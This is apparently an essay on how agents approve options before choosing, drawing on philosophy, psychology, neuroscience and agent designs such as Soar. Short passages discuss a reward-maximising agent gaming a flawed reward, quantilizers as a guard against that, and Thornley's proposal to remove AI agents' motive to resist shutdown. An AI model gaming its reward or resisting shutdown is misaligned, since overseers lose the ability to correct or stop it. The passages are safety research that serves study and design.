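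The quantilizer never chooses an action a with probability above D(a)/q. Suppose each action does some hidden harm, which is zero or more. Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up the results shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For example, if the motorcyclist does £500 of harm on average and the other options do none, the dispatchers cause an average of £5 of harm per parcel. The quantilizer causes an average of £25 with q = 0.2 and £50 with q = 0.1, and the maximiser causes £500.

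The guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function omits is harmful, or is beneficial only up to some known limit. Carey shows that if the omitted part's harm is limited but its benefit is not, pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. The bound also loosens when decisions repeat. Three separate draws with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games and heavy dependence on the base distribution among the design's weaknesses.

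Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed reward functions. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than the reward maximisers. Compared with agents that imitated human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizers would do well.

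MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but the two differ when the options are bad enough. A satisficer with fixed thresholds then rejects them all, whereas a quantilizer always keeps some, because its cutoff is a share of the base distribution. The quantilizer's top fraction is also an unusual approved set, because the designer trusts it as a whole without having accepted each member. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. The draw is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any individual apple. The reckless motorcyclist is likewise in the quantilizer's set without having been approved individually.

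Because of this, the selection rule matters as much as the set. The protection comes from drawing at random. An agent that formed the top fifth and then took the fastest option in it would send the motorcyclist every time, just as a maximiser would.

### Whether reasons can settle the choice

Levi's secondary criterion and the arbitrator's fairness test each give a further reason to choose one option. Joseph Raz thought that people often have no such reason and act perfectly well without one. His *Incommensurability and agency* (1999) contrasts the rationalist and classical conceptions of human agency. On the rationalist conception, a person typically does what she believes she has the strongest reasons to do. On the classical conception, which Raz favours, reasons make several options eligible and the will selects one.

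*Charity or char*, a Times Higher Education review of his work, describes someone who gets a modest pay rise and can either donate more to charity or employ a cleaner. The reasons for each are clear, but they differ so much in kind that she may be unable to rank the options, and it seems wrong to call them equal. She can work out by reasoning that both are eligible, but then she simply has to decide, and in identical circumstances she could rationally decide the other way.

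A rationalist will object that this leaves her action partly unexplained. Her reasons explain why she gave to charity rather than throwing the money away, but not why she gave to charity rather than hiring a cleaner. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, Raz accepts this and thinks that a person's view of her reasons typically isn't enough to explain why she does one particular thing. The rationalist replies that some further reason must have made the difference, even if she can't name it, since otherwise that part of her conduct looks like something that happened to her. People agonise over hard choices, which seems to support the rationalist, because there would be little point in searching for the better option if neither was better.

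The agonising is weak evidence, though, because a person has to examine her reasons before she can find out that they do not settle the matter. Requiring a further reason may also raise the same problem again. The assistant could adopt the rule "when in doubt, take the cheaper option", but "when in doubt, take the faster option" is just as sensible, so it would need another reason to prefer one rule to the other. It does have a good reason to stop deliberating and send the parcel, but that reason supports the taxi and the courier equally.

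So reasons can leave more than one option eligible. Raz's larger claim, that they typically do, is harder to defend. It depends on how often people who say they can't rank two options would find a difference if they thought longer, and we can't learn that from an argument about the nature of reasons.

Picking is an everyday version of the same situation. Someone facing identical cans on a supermarket shelf can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, who distinguished picking from choosing, also allow for picking when comparing the options is possible but not worth the effort, as when a traveller books one of several decent hotels without studying them all.

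Something must still cause her to reach for one can. According to *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011), the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. She may take the nearest can. Similarly, a program may take the first option in its list or use a random number, so it can select an option without preferring it. If a program always takes the first of two identical taxi firms, it can look as though it prefers that firm, but reversing the list would make it take the other one and show that it has no preference.

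The charity case differs slightly from the cans. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses such "Hard Cases", in which the agent has reasons for each option, but weighing them doesn't settle which to choose. An agent can still pick in a hard case, but its preferences have a different structure than in the case of the cans.

### Incomplete preferences and the money pump

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from a missing preference. Gray asks his students to compare saving a human life with winning a sum of money, and then with winning a slightly larger sum. Someone may prefer the larger sum to the smaller one and still not rank either against the life. If she had been indifferent between the life and the smaller sum, she would have preferred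 the larger sum to the life.

The same test works on the assistant. If it is indifferent between the taxi at £12 and the courier at £6, it should prefer the taxi at £11. If it still has no preference at that price, its preferences are incomplete.

If an agent's preferences are complete, more than one option can remain in the maximal set only when the options tie. The tie is harmless because the options are equally good, and a one-penny discount on one of them breaks it. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, the set can contain very different options, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't narrow the set to that option. The agent then needs a selection rule that its preferences don't supply.

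In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. It would then have no motive to use resources to prevent or cause its shutdown. But if it always chose the longer run when it had no preference, it would behave as though it wanted to stay on. Thornley and his colleagues therefore look for agents that choose at random between different lengths.

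The standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards even though it was willing to make each one. Suppose the assistant has booked a taxi at £12. It prefers a cheaper taxi to a more expensive one but has no preference between any taxi and the courier.

1. A broker offers to swap the taxi for the courier. The assistant has no preference between them, so it may accept.
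2. The broker then offers to swap the courier for the same taxi at £13. Again the assistant has no preference, so it may accept.

The assistant now has the ride it started with but has lost £1. An agent with complete and consistent preferences would have refused one of the swaps. If it had been indifferent between the £12 taxi and the courier, it would have preferred the courier to the £13 taxi and turned down the second swap.

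The usual reply is that the assistant was free to accept both swaps but did not have to. If it knows both offers in advance, it can compare the whole plans of keeping the taxi, swapping once and swapping twice. Swapping twice ends with a taxi at £13, which is worse than keeping the taxi at £12, so that plan is not maximal. If the offers come as a surprise, the assistant can follow the rule of never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down, which requires only memory. Having given up the £12 taxi, it refuses the £13 one. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), formalises a rule of this type and argues that an agent following it avoids such losses.

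The reply rebuts the charge that incomplete preferences must lead to losses, but it makes the agent's approvals harder to infer from its behaviour. With no history, the assistant would accept either the courier or a £13 taxi. After the first swap, it accepts only the courier. C therefore depends on what the agent has given up as well as on the menu, and an observer who missed the first swap would conclude that the assistant prefers the courier. Critics add that an agent with a long enough history might end up acting as though its preferences were complete, which would defeat Thornley's purpose. How far this happens is still in dispute.

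### Finding an approved set by removing options

Some agents record their approvals. In *Sequential Approval*, Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü (2018) give the examples of people who "like" posts, fill an online shopping cart or match with possible partners on a dating site. A person can like any number of posts without having to choose among them, and she may or may not buy what is in her cart. In *A model of approval with an application to list design*, they treat such acts as expressions of interest that fall short of a final selection. Carts and wish lists are direct evidence that people can have a positive attitude to several options at once. They are weaker evidence of which options a person would take, since adding a coat to a cart doesn't commit her to buying it.

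Most agents leave a record only of what they chose, not of everything they approved. If an assistant that chooses only options it approves takes the taxi from the full menu of four, its approved set could be any of the eight that include the taxi. An experimenter can narrow these down by removing each option the assistant chooses and running the decision again. The menu must always include "do nothing" so that the assistant is never forced to take an option it rejects.

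| Options on the menu, besides "do nothing" | What the assistant does | Approved sets that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, courier, van, post | Takes the taxi | 8 |
| Courier, van, post | Takes the courier | 4 |
| Van, post | Takes the van | 2 |
| Post | Does nothing | 1 |

The approved set is the taxi, the courier and the van. In general, if an agent approves k of the options, the test finds them all in at most k + 1 runs, because the first time the agent does nothing, it finds every option still on the menu unacceptable. If the agent selects by preference, the order of its selections also gives its ranking of the approved options. If it picks at random, the test still finds the set, but the order doesn't show a ranking.

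If "do nothing" had not been an option in the last run, the assistant would have posted the parcel. The result would have looked the same whether the assistant approved of posting it or did so only as a last resort.

The test assumes that the agent does nothing only when it approves none of the options. An agent that finds the van acceptable but doesn't make the effort to call it would appear to reject it. The test also assumes that the agent considers every option on the menu, since it can't select an option it hasn't noticed. Finally, the agent must be in the same state in each run, with the same budget and no memory of earlier runs. This is hard to achieve with people, who learn and get bored, but easier with software, because an experimenter can often restart a program from a saved state.

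The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent's approval of an option doesn't depend on what else is available. If the agent takes the van when the taxi and the courier are gone, the experimenter concludes that it approved of the van all along. The assumption holds for an agent with fixed thresholds, but it can fail for one that approves the undominated options and selects the fastest. Such an agent might approve only the taxi, the courier and the post on the full menu. Once the taxi and the courier are gone, nothing dominates the van, so the agent takes it, and the experimenter wrongly adds it to the original approved set.

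Manzini and Mariotti's arbitrator would mislead the experimenter further. She picks b from the full menu, c once b is removed, and a when it is the only option left. The experimenter would wrongly infer that she accepted all three from the start and ranked them b, c, a. She never shortlists a while c is available, and she picks a over b when those are the only two options.

Menus can also affect approval by giving the assistant information. If an armoured van is among the options, the assistant may infer that there are thieves nearby and stop approving the bicycle. Manners can also make approval depend on the menu. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left. It would seem to an experimenter who had just removed the other apple that she didn't want apples at all. Sen also argues that preferences can depend on who does the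 choosing. An assistant might accept the most expensive taxi if its employer booked it, but never book that taxi itself.

An experimenter can check for menu effects by removing options that the agent did not select. If the assistant takes the taxi from the full menu, it should still take the taxi when the post is missing. The most thorough check is to test every possible menu. With four options that can each be present or absent alongside "do nothing", there are 16 menus, and each further option doubles the number. If removing an unselected option ever changes the selection, approval or preference depends on the menu, and the experimenter can't use the removal test to identify the approved set.

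An agent can pass this check on all 16 menus without having a separate approval step. One assistant might discard every option that breaks the limits, book the cheapest of the rest, and do nothing if none is left. Another might have no limits, only a single ranking: courier, taxi, van, do nothing, post. Both behave identically on every menu, but for the second assistant "approved" just means "ranked above doing nothing".

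Manzini and Mariotti's theorem has the same limitation. It shows when an agent's choices look as if they came from a shortlist, but the proof constructs the two criteria, P₁ and P₂, from the choices themselves, so they need not correspond to anything the agent does. For an agent with one complete ranking, even the shortlist is arbitrary. A theorist can let P₁ eliminate nothing and use P₂ to choose from the whole menu, or use the complete ranking as P₁, which leaves only one option on the shortlist. Both descriptions predict every choice correctly, so evidence for a real approval step has to come from how the agent reaches its decision.

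## Whether people approve options before they choose

Some experiments in psychology and neuroscience bear on whether approval is a separate step from choice, and their findings differ with the kind of decision. People who work through a list of options seem to screen it first, whereas a monkey reaching for one of two targets may never have more than one reach in mind.

### Screening against standards

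In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell developed image theory, which describes a decision as two tests. In the compatibility test, a person checks each option against her standards and rejects the ones that fit badly. If several remain, she compares them in the profitability test and chooses the best. Her standards come from three "images", which hold her principles, her goals and the plans she has already adopted.

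Beach, Smith and colleagues (1988), in *Image theory*, examined whether a simple counting rule could describe the compatibility test. In its general form, such a rule adds up an option's violations:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is 1 if the option breaks a given standard and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that standard's importance. The person rejects the option if V is above her threshold.

Suppose a woman wants a flat that costs at most £900 a month, is within half an hour of work, allows her dog and has a lift. The rent limit has a weight of 2, the other standards each have a weight of 1, and she rejects any flat whose failed standards add up to more than her threshold of 1. She therefore rejects every flat over £900 and every flat that fails two of the other standards, but she keeps one that only lacks a lift. A good view makes no difference, because the rule counts only faults.

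The flats she hasn't rejected are her approved set, and there can be several. But a flat stays in the set merely by not being bad enough to reject. This test is weaker than Aquinas's requirement that a person be inclined toward an option to consent to it.

*Broadening the Definition of Decision Making*, a 1993 article on image theory, argues that researchers had studied choice almost exclusively and neglected how options get into the set from which people choose, and that this screening matters far more than researchers had appreciated.

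If screening is a separate step, it might affect how people choose among the options that pass. Suppose the woman screens flats by rent and two pass, one at £620 and one at £890. She then learns about their kitchens. Does the £270 difference in rent still count when she compares them?

Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach (1992) ran seven experiments on this question in *The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options*. People received some information early in the task and some later, and evaluated the options before choosing the best. Early information generally influenced these evaluations less than later information did, whether or not people had screened out unattractive options. When an event split the task in two, early information had almost no influence. Repeating it at the time of the evaluation restored its influence, unless the event was the screening.

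Screening seems to reduce the rent to a verdict, "affordable", which both flats share, so the rent no longer helps people choose between them. This explains the result better than forgetting, which is ruled out because repetition failed, or a single running score for each flat, which would still include the rent. The result is some evidence for the separation test, because the rent decides whether a flat is approved but has little effect on how the approved flats compare.

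The screening was part of the experimental task, so the results don't show how often people screen options unprompted. The effect also appeared when someone else had done the screening, so knowing that the options had passed may be enough to produce it, without the person's own act of approval.

### What comes to mind

People can screen only the options that occur to them. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied how options come to mind, using nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They distinguish two kinds of value. An option's cached value is a stored average of how good it has been in the past, such as "steak is good". Its context-specific value depends on the present situation, such as whether tonight's guest is a vegetarian, and takes effort to work out. They propose that cached values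 bring a few options to mind and that people then work out context-specific values for those few.

A simulation shows why it might be sensible to evaluate only a few actions before choosing. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in context takes 1 unit, performing one takes 25, and looking up cached values takes no time. An agent that evaluates every action has time to perform only one, while an agent that relies on cached values alone can perform 41 but chooses them less well. Unless the cached values matched the values in context perfectly, agents earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

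Morris and colleagues sought to separate the two kinds of value in people by using a situation in which usual favourites were poor choices. They asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist or chewy or had seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how good it would be that evening.

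Among the 185 people analysed, 66 per cent of the dishes that came to mind scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, and 49 per cent scored above it for suitability that evening. General liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). Suitability was the stronger predictor of what people chose. Of the chosen dishes, 85 per cent scored above the middle for suitability, and general liking had no significant effect on choice.

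With food, the researchers couldn't know which dishes had failed to come to mind, so they had to estimate those probabilities. They avoided this problem in a second task by using the twelve months. Participants first spent 132 trials learning an arbitrary point value, from 1 to 12, for each month. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May, and the instructions made clear that the points were irrelevant. In three experiments, with 324, 373 and 326 people analysed, months with more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. Points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those that came to mind, but the third letter had a large effect.

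Points had a small effect on what came to mind, and the effect disappeared in a later version in which every month lost points. The method also relies on people remembering what they had thought of. Still, in both tasks, the factors that brought options to mind differed greatly from those that drove people's choices.

The lists of dishes contain candidates, and people weren't asked which of them they would have accepted. A third of the dishes that came to mind after the imaginary surgery scored below the middle for suitability, and people were explicitly asked for rejected ones. In another experiment, with 387 people analysed, some had to name the dinner they would least want. They were over six times as likely to think of a dish they liked as people asked for their favourite were to think of one they disliked. Someone who likes lasagne and thinks of it while looking for the worst possible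 dinner has not approved it for that purpose.

Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out, though, that the options people generate already carry some "evaluative load", since nobody considering what to do next lists standing on her head. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, divide many decisions into generating options, evaluating them and choosing the best, and argue that people build the set of options as they go. The steps may therefore overlap. Morris and colleagues likewise suppose that people generate a few options, evaluate them and decide whether to look for more. Someone who decides this way may approve one option before thinking of the next.

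### Choosing and rejecting

In image theory, people first reject some options and then choose among the rest. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that, even with only two options, people's decisions depended on whether they were asked to choose one or reject one, though the result should be the same either way.

*Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) describes Shafir's best-known problem, in which people decide the custody of a child. One parent has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. The other has a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travels a lot for work, has minor health problems and has an extremely active social life. Shafir asked some people which parent should get custody and others which parent should be denied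 it. In the first group, 64 per cent awarded custody to the second parent, and in the other, 55 per cent denied that parent custody. These figures add up to 119 per cent, but they would add up to about 100 if denying custody were simply the reverse of awarding it.

Shafir's explanation was that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, so an option with many of both is chosen and rejected disproportionately often.

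Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, lists the project's result as a small effect in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) then tested all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect. The average effect was almost exactly zero.

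Shafir and Cheek replied that the descriptions were out of date. In their surveys, people now rated several of the average parent's supposedly neutral features, such as average working hours, as clearly positive. The researchers wrote two new versions of the custody problem with updated features, and the effect reappeared in both.

| Version of the custody problem | People | Awarded to the mixed parent | Denied to the mixed parent | Sum |
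|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, original wording | 1,026 | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

The second new version, with 564 people, gave a sum of 119 per cent. These results are convincing evidence that the effect exists. They don't show how common it is in ordinary decisions, because the researchers chose the features to give the effect a fair chance of appearing.

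Chandrashekar and colleagues favour a different explanation, which the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. He argued that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to differences between options when choosing. People asked to choose should therefore favour a mixed option more than people asked to reject do if it is the better one overall, and less if it is the worse one. The clearest cases in their data fit this. In two lottery problems, over 80 per cent of people chose the mixed lottery, and the sums were 113 and 119 per cent. In a voting problem, only 9 per cent chose the mixed candidate, and the sum was 80 per cent.

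None of this measures approval directly, because everyone had to end up with one option. But it suggests that approval would be difficult to measure, because the flat-hunter may end up with a different shortlist if she crosses out the flats she wouldn't take than if she ticks the ones she would. If she had a single stored verdict on each flat, both methods would give the same shortlist.

### Several movements at once

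People also choose between physical movements, such as when they reach for a cup. *Cortical mechanisms of action selection* (Cisek, 2007) proposes that the brain specifies several possible actions in parallel, and that these compete while information about goals and rewards strengthens some and weakens others, until one wins. Cisek calls this the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a nearby handle. The conventional view is that the brain builds up a picture of the world, decides what to do and only then plans the movement.

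The main recordings behind the hypothesis come from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements. Many cells there fire most before a reach in one particular direction, called their preferred direction. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, showed a monkey two possible targets before a further cue indicated which one to reach for. Of the direction-tuned cells involved in the task, 43 per cent fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together, the cells sustained two signals at once, one for each possible reach, and later reflected which reach was selected.

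This challenges the order test. If the hypothesis is right, the approved set is never complete before selection begins, because information about which action is better affects the competition while the actions are still taking shape. Removing one of the competing actions could still change the outcome, so the process might pass the causal half of the test, but it would fail the half that requires approval to come first.

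A reach can be prepared without being approved, just as a dish can come to mind without being an acceptable dinner, so the two signals do not show that the plurality test is met. The signals also may not have been present at the same time. The earlier researchers recorded cells one at a time and averaged over many trials. *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) showed how this can mislead. If a monkey plans only one reach at a time but nearly always starts with the right-hand target, a cell that fires most for rightward reaches will fire on almost every trial, including those on which the left-hand target turns out to be correct, and the averages will suggest two plans.

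Dekleva and colleagues therefore recorded many cells at once in two macaques, using arrays of 96 electrodes, to read the monkeys' plans on single trials. The two targets always lay in opposite directions. When averaged across trials, the activity again appeared to represent both reaches. For single trials, the researchers used an index from 0 to 1 that rises when the activity resembles both reaches. In simulations of a brain that holds two plans, the index exceeded 0.2 in 84 per cent of cases for one monkey and 87 per cent for the other. In the real two-target trials, it exceeded 0.2 in 6 and 3 per cent of cases respectively, barely more than when there was only one target.

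The monkeys seemed to start with one plan and switch if the cue required it. When no cue came, the initial plan often predicted which target they reached for. This result fails the plurality test, at least for this part of the brain in this task. Another part of the brain might still have represented the other target as a place the monkeys could reach if necessary, without preparing the reach.

Research hasn't settled whether people approve options before they choose. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people were slower to start a reach, but better at stopping it, when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one. The researchers conclude that competing actions weaken each other. But a person with a single, tentative plan might also start late and stop easily, so the result doesn't rule out Dekleva and colleagues' account.

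Another limitation of recordings is that neural activity can reflect a decision without producing it. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, another study of single trials, leaves open whether the premotor and motor areas help make decisions. To apply the order test to a monkey, researchers would have to suppress one of the two signals and see whether the reach changes.

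### Deliberate decisions and fast movements

The experiments on screening, generating options, and choosing versus rejecting all concern deliberate decisions about options people can describe in words. Even in the tasks with time limits, people had 25 or 30 seconds. The evidence on affordance competition concerns arm movements. In the task Dekleva and colleagues used, the signal to move came at most about two seconds after the targets appeared.

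The disagreement may therefore come partly from comparing different kinds of action. A flat-hunter choosing among three flats would sign any of the leases with much the same hand movement, so she isn't preparing three different movements. A tennis player returning a serve has no time to check a forehand against her principles. One person can perform both kinds of action within a minute, as when Fifi weighs the bus against the taxi and then waves with whichever arm is free.

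But the difference in speed doesn't resolve the whole disagreement. Flats on a shortlist might also compete, gaining and losing strength as the woman thinks about them, and "acceptable" might be only her word for the ones she could still choose. Repeating information after screening doesn't restore its influence, which counts against this explanation, because if the flats were still competing, a reminder of the lower rent should help the cheaper one. The reaching experiments can't settle the question, since a monkey with two targets has nothing to screen out.

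## Agent architectures with separate approval and selection steps

Several well-known designs for artificial agents have one step that lets options through and another that chooses among them. Because programmers wrote these steps separately, the designs pass most or all of the three tests by construction, whereas researchers have to infer from experiments whether people and monkeys approve options before choosing one. It is less clear whether the first step amounts to approval, because an option can often get through it without any part of the program having judged it good enough.

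### How Soar selects an action

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general-purpose program that gives an agent its memories and its method of making decisions. Programmers add knowledge about a task in the form of if-then rules. The actions available to a Soar agent are called operators, and they can be physical movements or internal steps such as adding two numbers.

The Soar manual divides each decision cycle into five phases. In the input phase, new sensor data enter working memory, which holds a description of the current situation. In the proposal phase, rules propose operators and compare them. Every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, which can cause more rules to match. When no new rule matches, the decision phase begins, and a fixed procedure selects one operator. Further rules carry out that operator in the application phase, and the program sends any commands to the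 outside world in the output phase.

In Soar, rules influence the decision by creating "preferences." The term is broader than in philosophy, because some Soar preferences apply to a single operator without comparing it with another.

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is a candidate |
| Reject | The operator is not a candidate |
| Better, worse | One operator beats another |
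| Best | The operator beats any that lacks this mark, unless a rule makes another one better |
| Worst | Select the operator only if there is no alternative |
| Indifferent | The operator is as good or as bad as the alternatives, or as one named alternative |
| Require, prohibit | The agent must, or must not, select the operator if it is to reach its goal |

The procedure has eight steps. Some of them can end in an impasse, which means that the preferences don't allow a selection.

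1. If exactly one operator has a "require" mark, and it has no "prohibit" mark, select it. If several have the mark, or a required operator is also prohibited, stop at a constraint-failure impasse.
2. Otherwise, collect all the operators marked acceptable.
3. Remove any marked "prohibit".
4. Remove any marked "reject". If one operator remains, select it. If none remains, stop at a no-change impasse.
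5. Remove any operator that is worse than another candidate. If one remains, select it. If none remains, because each is worse than some other, stop at a conflict impasse.
6. If any of the remaining operators has a "best" mark, remove those that lack it. If one remains, select it.
7. Remove any marked "worst", unless they all are. If one remains, select it.
8. If the remaining operators are all indifferent to one another, select one of them, by default at random. If they are not, stop at a tie impasse.

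An older help page, *SOAR*, groups acceptance and rejection under "feasibility" and the comparative marks under "desirability". This is close to the distinction between approving an option and preferring it, but feasibility is weaker than approval.

### Filling, emptying and pouring

The Soar tutorial teaches the procedure with a puzzle. An agent has a five-gallon jug, a three-gallon jug and a well, and must end up with one gallon in the small jug. The quickest solution takes four steps. The agent fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small jug again and pours until the large jug is full, which leaves one gallon in the small one.

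One rule proposes filling any jug that isn't full, another proposes emptying any jug that has water in it, and a third proposes pouring from a jug with water into one with room. After the first step of the solution, the small jug is full and the large one is empty. The rules then propose three operators: filling the large jug, emptying the small jug, and pouring from the small jug into the large one. All three have an acceptable mark, so which one the agent selects depends on their other marks.

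| Other marks | What the procedure does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring is better than filling and better than emptying | Step 5 removes filling and emptying | The agent pours |
| All three are indifferent | Step 8 selects at random | The agent does any of the three |
| All three are indifferent, and emptying is also "worst" | Step 7 removes emptying, and step 8 selects at random | The agent fills or pours |
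| Pouring is better than emptying | Step 5 removes emptying, and step 8 finds nothing to compare filling with pouring | Tie impasse |
| None | Step 8 finds no comparisons at all | Tie impasse |

The "worst" mark comes from a tutorial rule that discourages the agent from undoing its last step, here by emptying the jug it has just filled. Such rules help only a little. With them, the agent needed an average of 108 decisions over ten runs in the tutorial.

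If all three operators are marked as indifferent, Soar acts at once, but if they have no comparative marks, it stops. *Part V* of the Soar tutorial, which covers planning, explains why. A programmer should mark operators as indifferent only when they are known to be equally good, not when nobody knows which is best. Contrary to this advice, the tutorial's early programs mark every operator as indifferent to make Soar select at random, even though pouring shortens the route to the goal and the other two operators lengthen it. An observer who saw only the random selections couldn't tell whether the options were equally good or the programmer had marked them as indifferent for convenience.

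Soar also treats operators as indifferent only when rules make them so. Suppose rules make filling indifferent to pouring and pouring indifferent to emptying, but no rule connects filling with emptying. The three are not all indifferent to one another, so Soar reaches a tie impasse.

At an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a new problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. In the tutorial, the agent breaks a tie by trying each operator on an internal copy of the jugs. It marks an operator "best" if it leads to the goal and "reject" if it leads to failure. If the agent started its search when both jugs were empty, emptying the small jug would return it to that state, which the tutorial's rules count as a failure, so the agent rejects emptying. Pouring lies on a path to the goal, and the agent marks it "best" once the search has found that path.

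The search can thus remove an operator from the candidates after the agent has begun comparing them. In such cases, approval and selection alternate, but the final run of the procedure still removes rejected operators before comparing the rest.

Soar can store the result of the search as a new rule, a process called chunking. When the same situation comes up again, the rule supplies the mark immediately, so no tie occurs. The agent then acts as fast as one whose programmer ranked the operators in advance.

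### What "acceptable" means in Soar

Soar's closest equivalent to an approved set is the group of operators that remain after step 4. Each is marked "acceptable" and is not marked "reject" or "prohibit". The group can contain several operators, so Soar passes the plurality test.

Soar also passes the separation test. Suppose its rules rank pouring above the other two operators. A new rule that rejects filling the large jug removes that operator from the set, but the agent still pours. If the rules instead rank emptying highest, the set stays the same but the agent empties the jug.

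The order test is also positive, because removing the acceptable mark from pouring before the decision makes the agent do something else. Removing it afterwards has an effect too. If the jugs were real and someone emptied the small one just after the agent selected pouring, the rule that proposed pouring would no longer match, and Soar would drop the operator and select a new one in the next decision phase.

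Only the "require" mark bypasses this order. At step 1, Soar selects a required operator without checking whether it is marked "acceptable" or whether another rule has rejected it. A program that uses "require" can therefore select an operator outside the approved set.

An acceptable mark indicates that an operator is available for selection, whether or not the agent should select it (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*), so the mark does not by itself show approval. The tutorial likewise separates when an operator can apply from when it should.

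In a second puzzle from Soar's tutorial, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river by boat, and the attempt fails if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on one bank. The tutorial recommends leaving this condition out of the proposal rules, because working out which crossings are safe is part of solving the puzzle. The agent therefore marks crossings as acceptable even if they would leave the missionaries outnumbered. It may reject them later, but only if it has a rule or a search that detects the failure. Until then, an operator stays in the set after step 4 simply because no rule or search has rejected it.

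Other programs put more of the judgement into the proposal. Laird describes a robot that proposes moving forward only if it is trying to pick up an object, can see the object, is lined up with it but still too far away, and has a clear path. A proposal that meets all these conditions is much closer to approval. Both programs mark their proposals the same way, so a reader has to check the rules to find out how much the mark means.

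In Aquinas's account, consent follows a judgement that the action would be suitable. In Soar, an operator can be marked acceptable without any such judgement, so the agent can move towards an action that nothing has evaluated. If the operator is the only candidate, the acceptable mark is enough for Soar to select it. Also marking it "worst" has no effect in that case, because the procedure ends at step 4.

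Aquinas also held that when a person approves of only one means, consent and choice are the same act in reality. In Soar, proposal and selection stay separate even when only one operator is proposed. A rule writes the proposal into working memory with a plus sign, and the decision procedure then records its selection in a second entry without the sign, which no rule can write.

### Plans that filter options

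Soar's proposal rules respond to the current situation, while another group of designs uses what the agent already plans to do. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent whose plans reduce the number of options it has to think about. The design is meant to save time, because the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and make its reasoning obsolete. The survey page *Bratman, Israel and Pollack* calls the design IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

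The agent's plans are usually incomplete. For example, it may plan to read a particular book today without having decided how to get it. One component of the agent, the means-end reasoner, proposes ways to fill the gap, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it at a bookshop. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when something in the surroundings changes. Each option then goes through the following process:

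1. A compatibility filter checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans.
2. At the same time, an override mechanism checks whether the option meets any of the conditions for reopening a plan.
3. Deliberation weighs the options that passed the filter against one another. If the override has readmitted an option that failed the filter, deliberation weighs it against the plan it conflicts with.
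4. The option that wins becomes an intention, and from then on it is one of the plans that the filter checks against.

An agent that plans to spend all its cash on lunch can still plan to buy a book, because it might pay by card, but buying the book with cash fails the filter.

The override has to strike a balance, which Bratman and colleagues illustrate with Rosie, a robot that repairs computers. Rosie has set out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and has brought a new tube.

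| What Rosie finds on arrival | Does it reconsider? | What it does | Did that policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turns up the contrast | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Yes | Repairs it | No, deliberating costs more than it gains |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, the plan stays the same |
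| There is a spare tube of an inferior type | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Uses its own tube | No |
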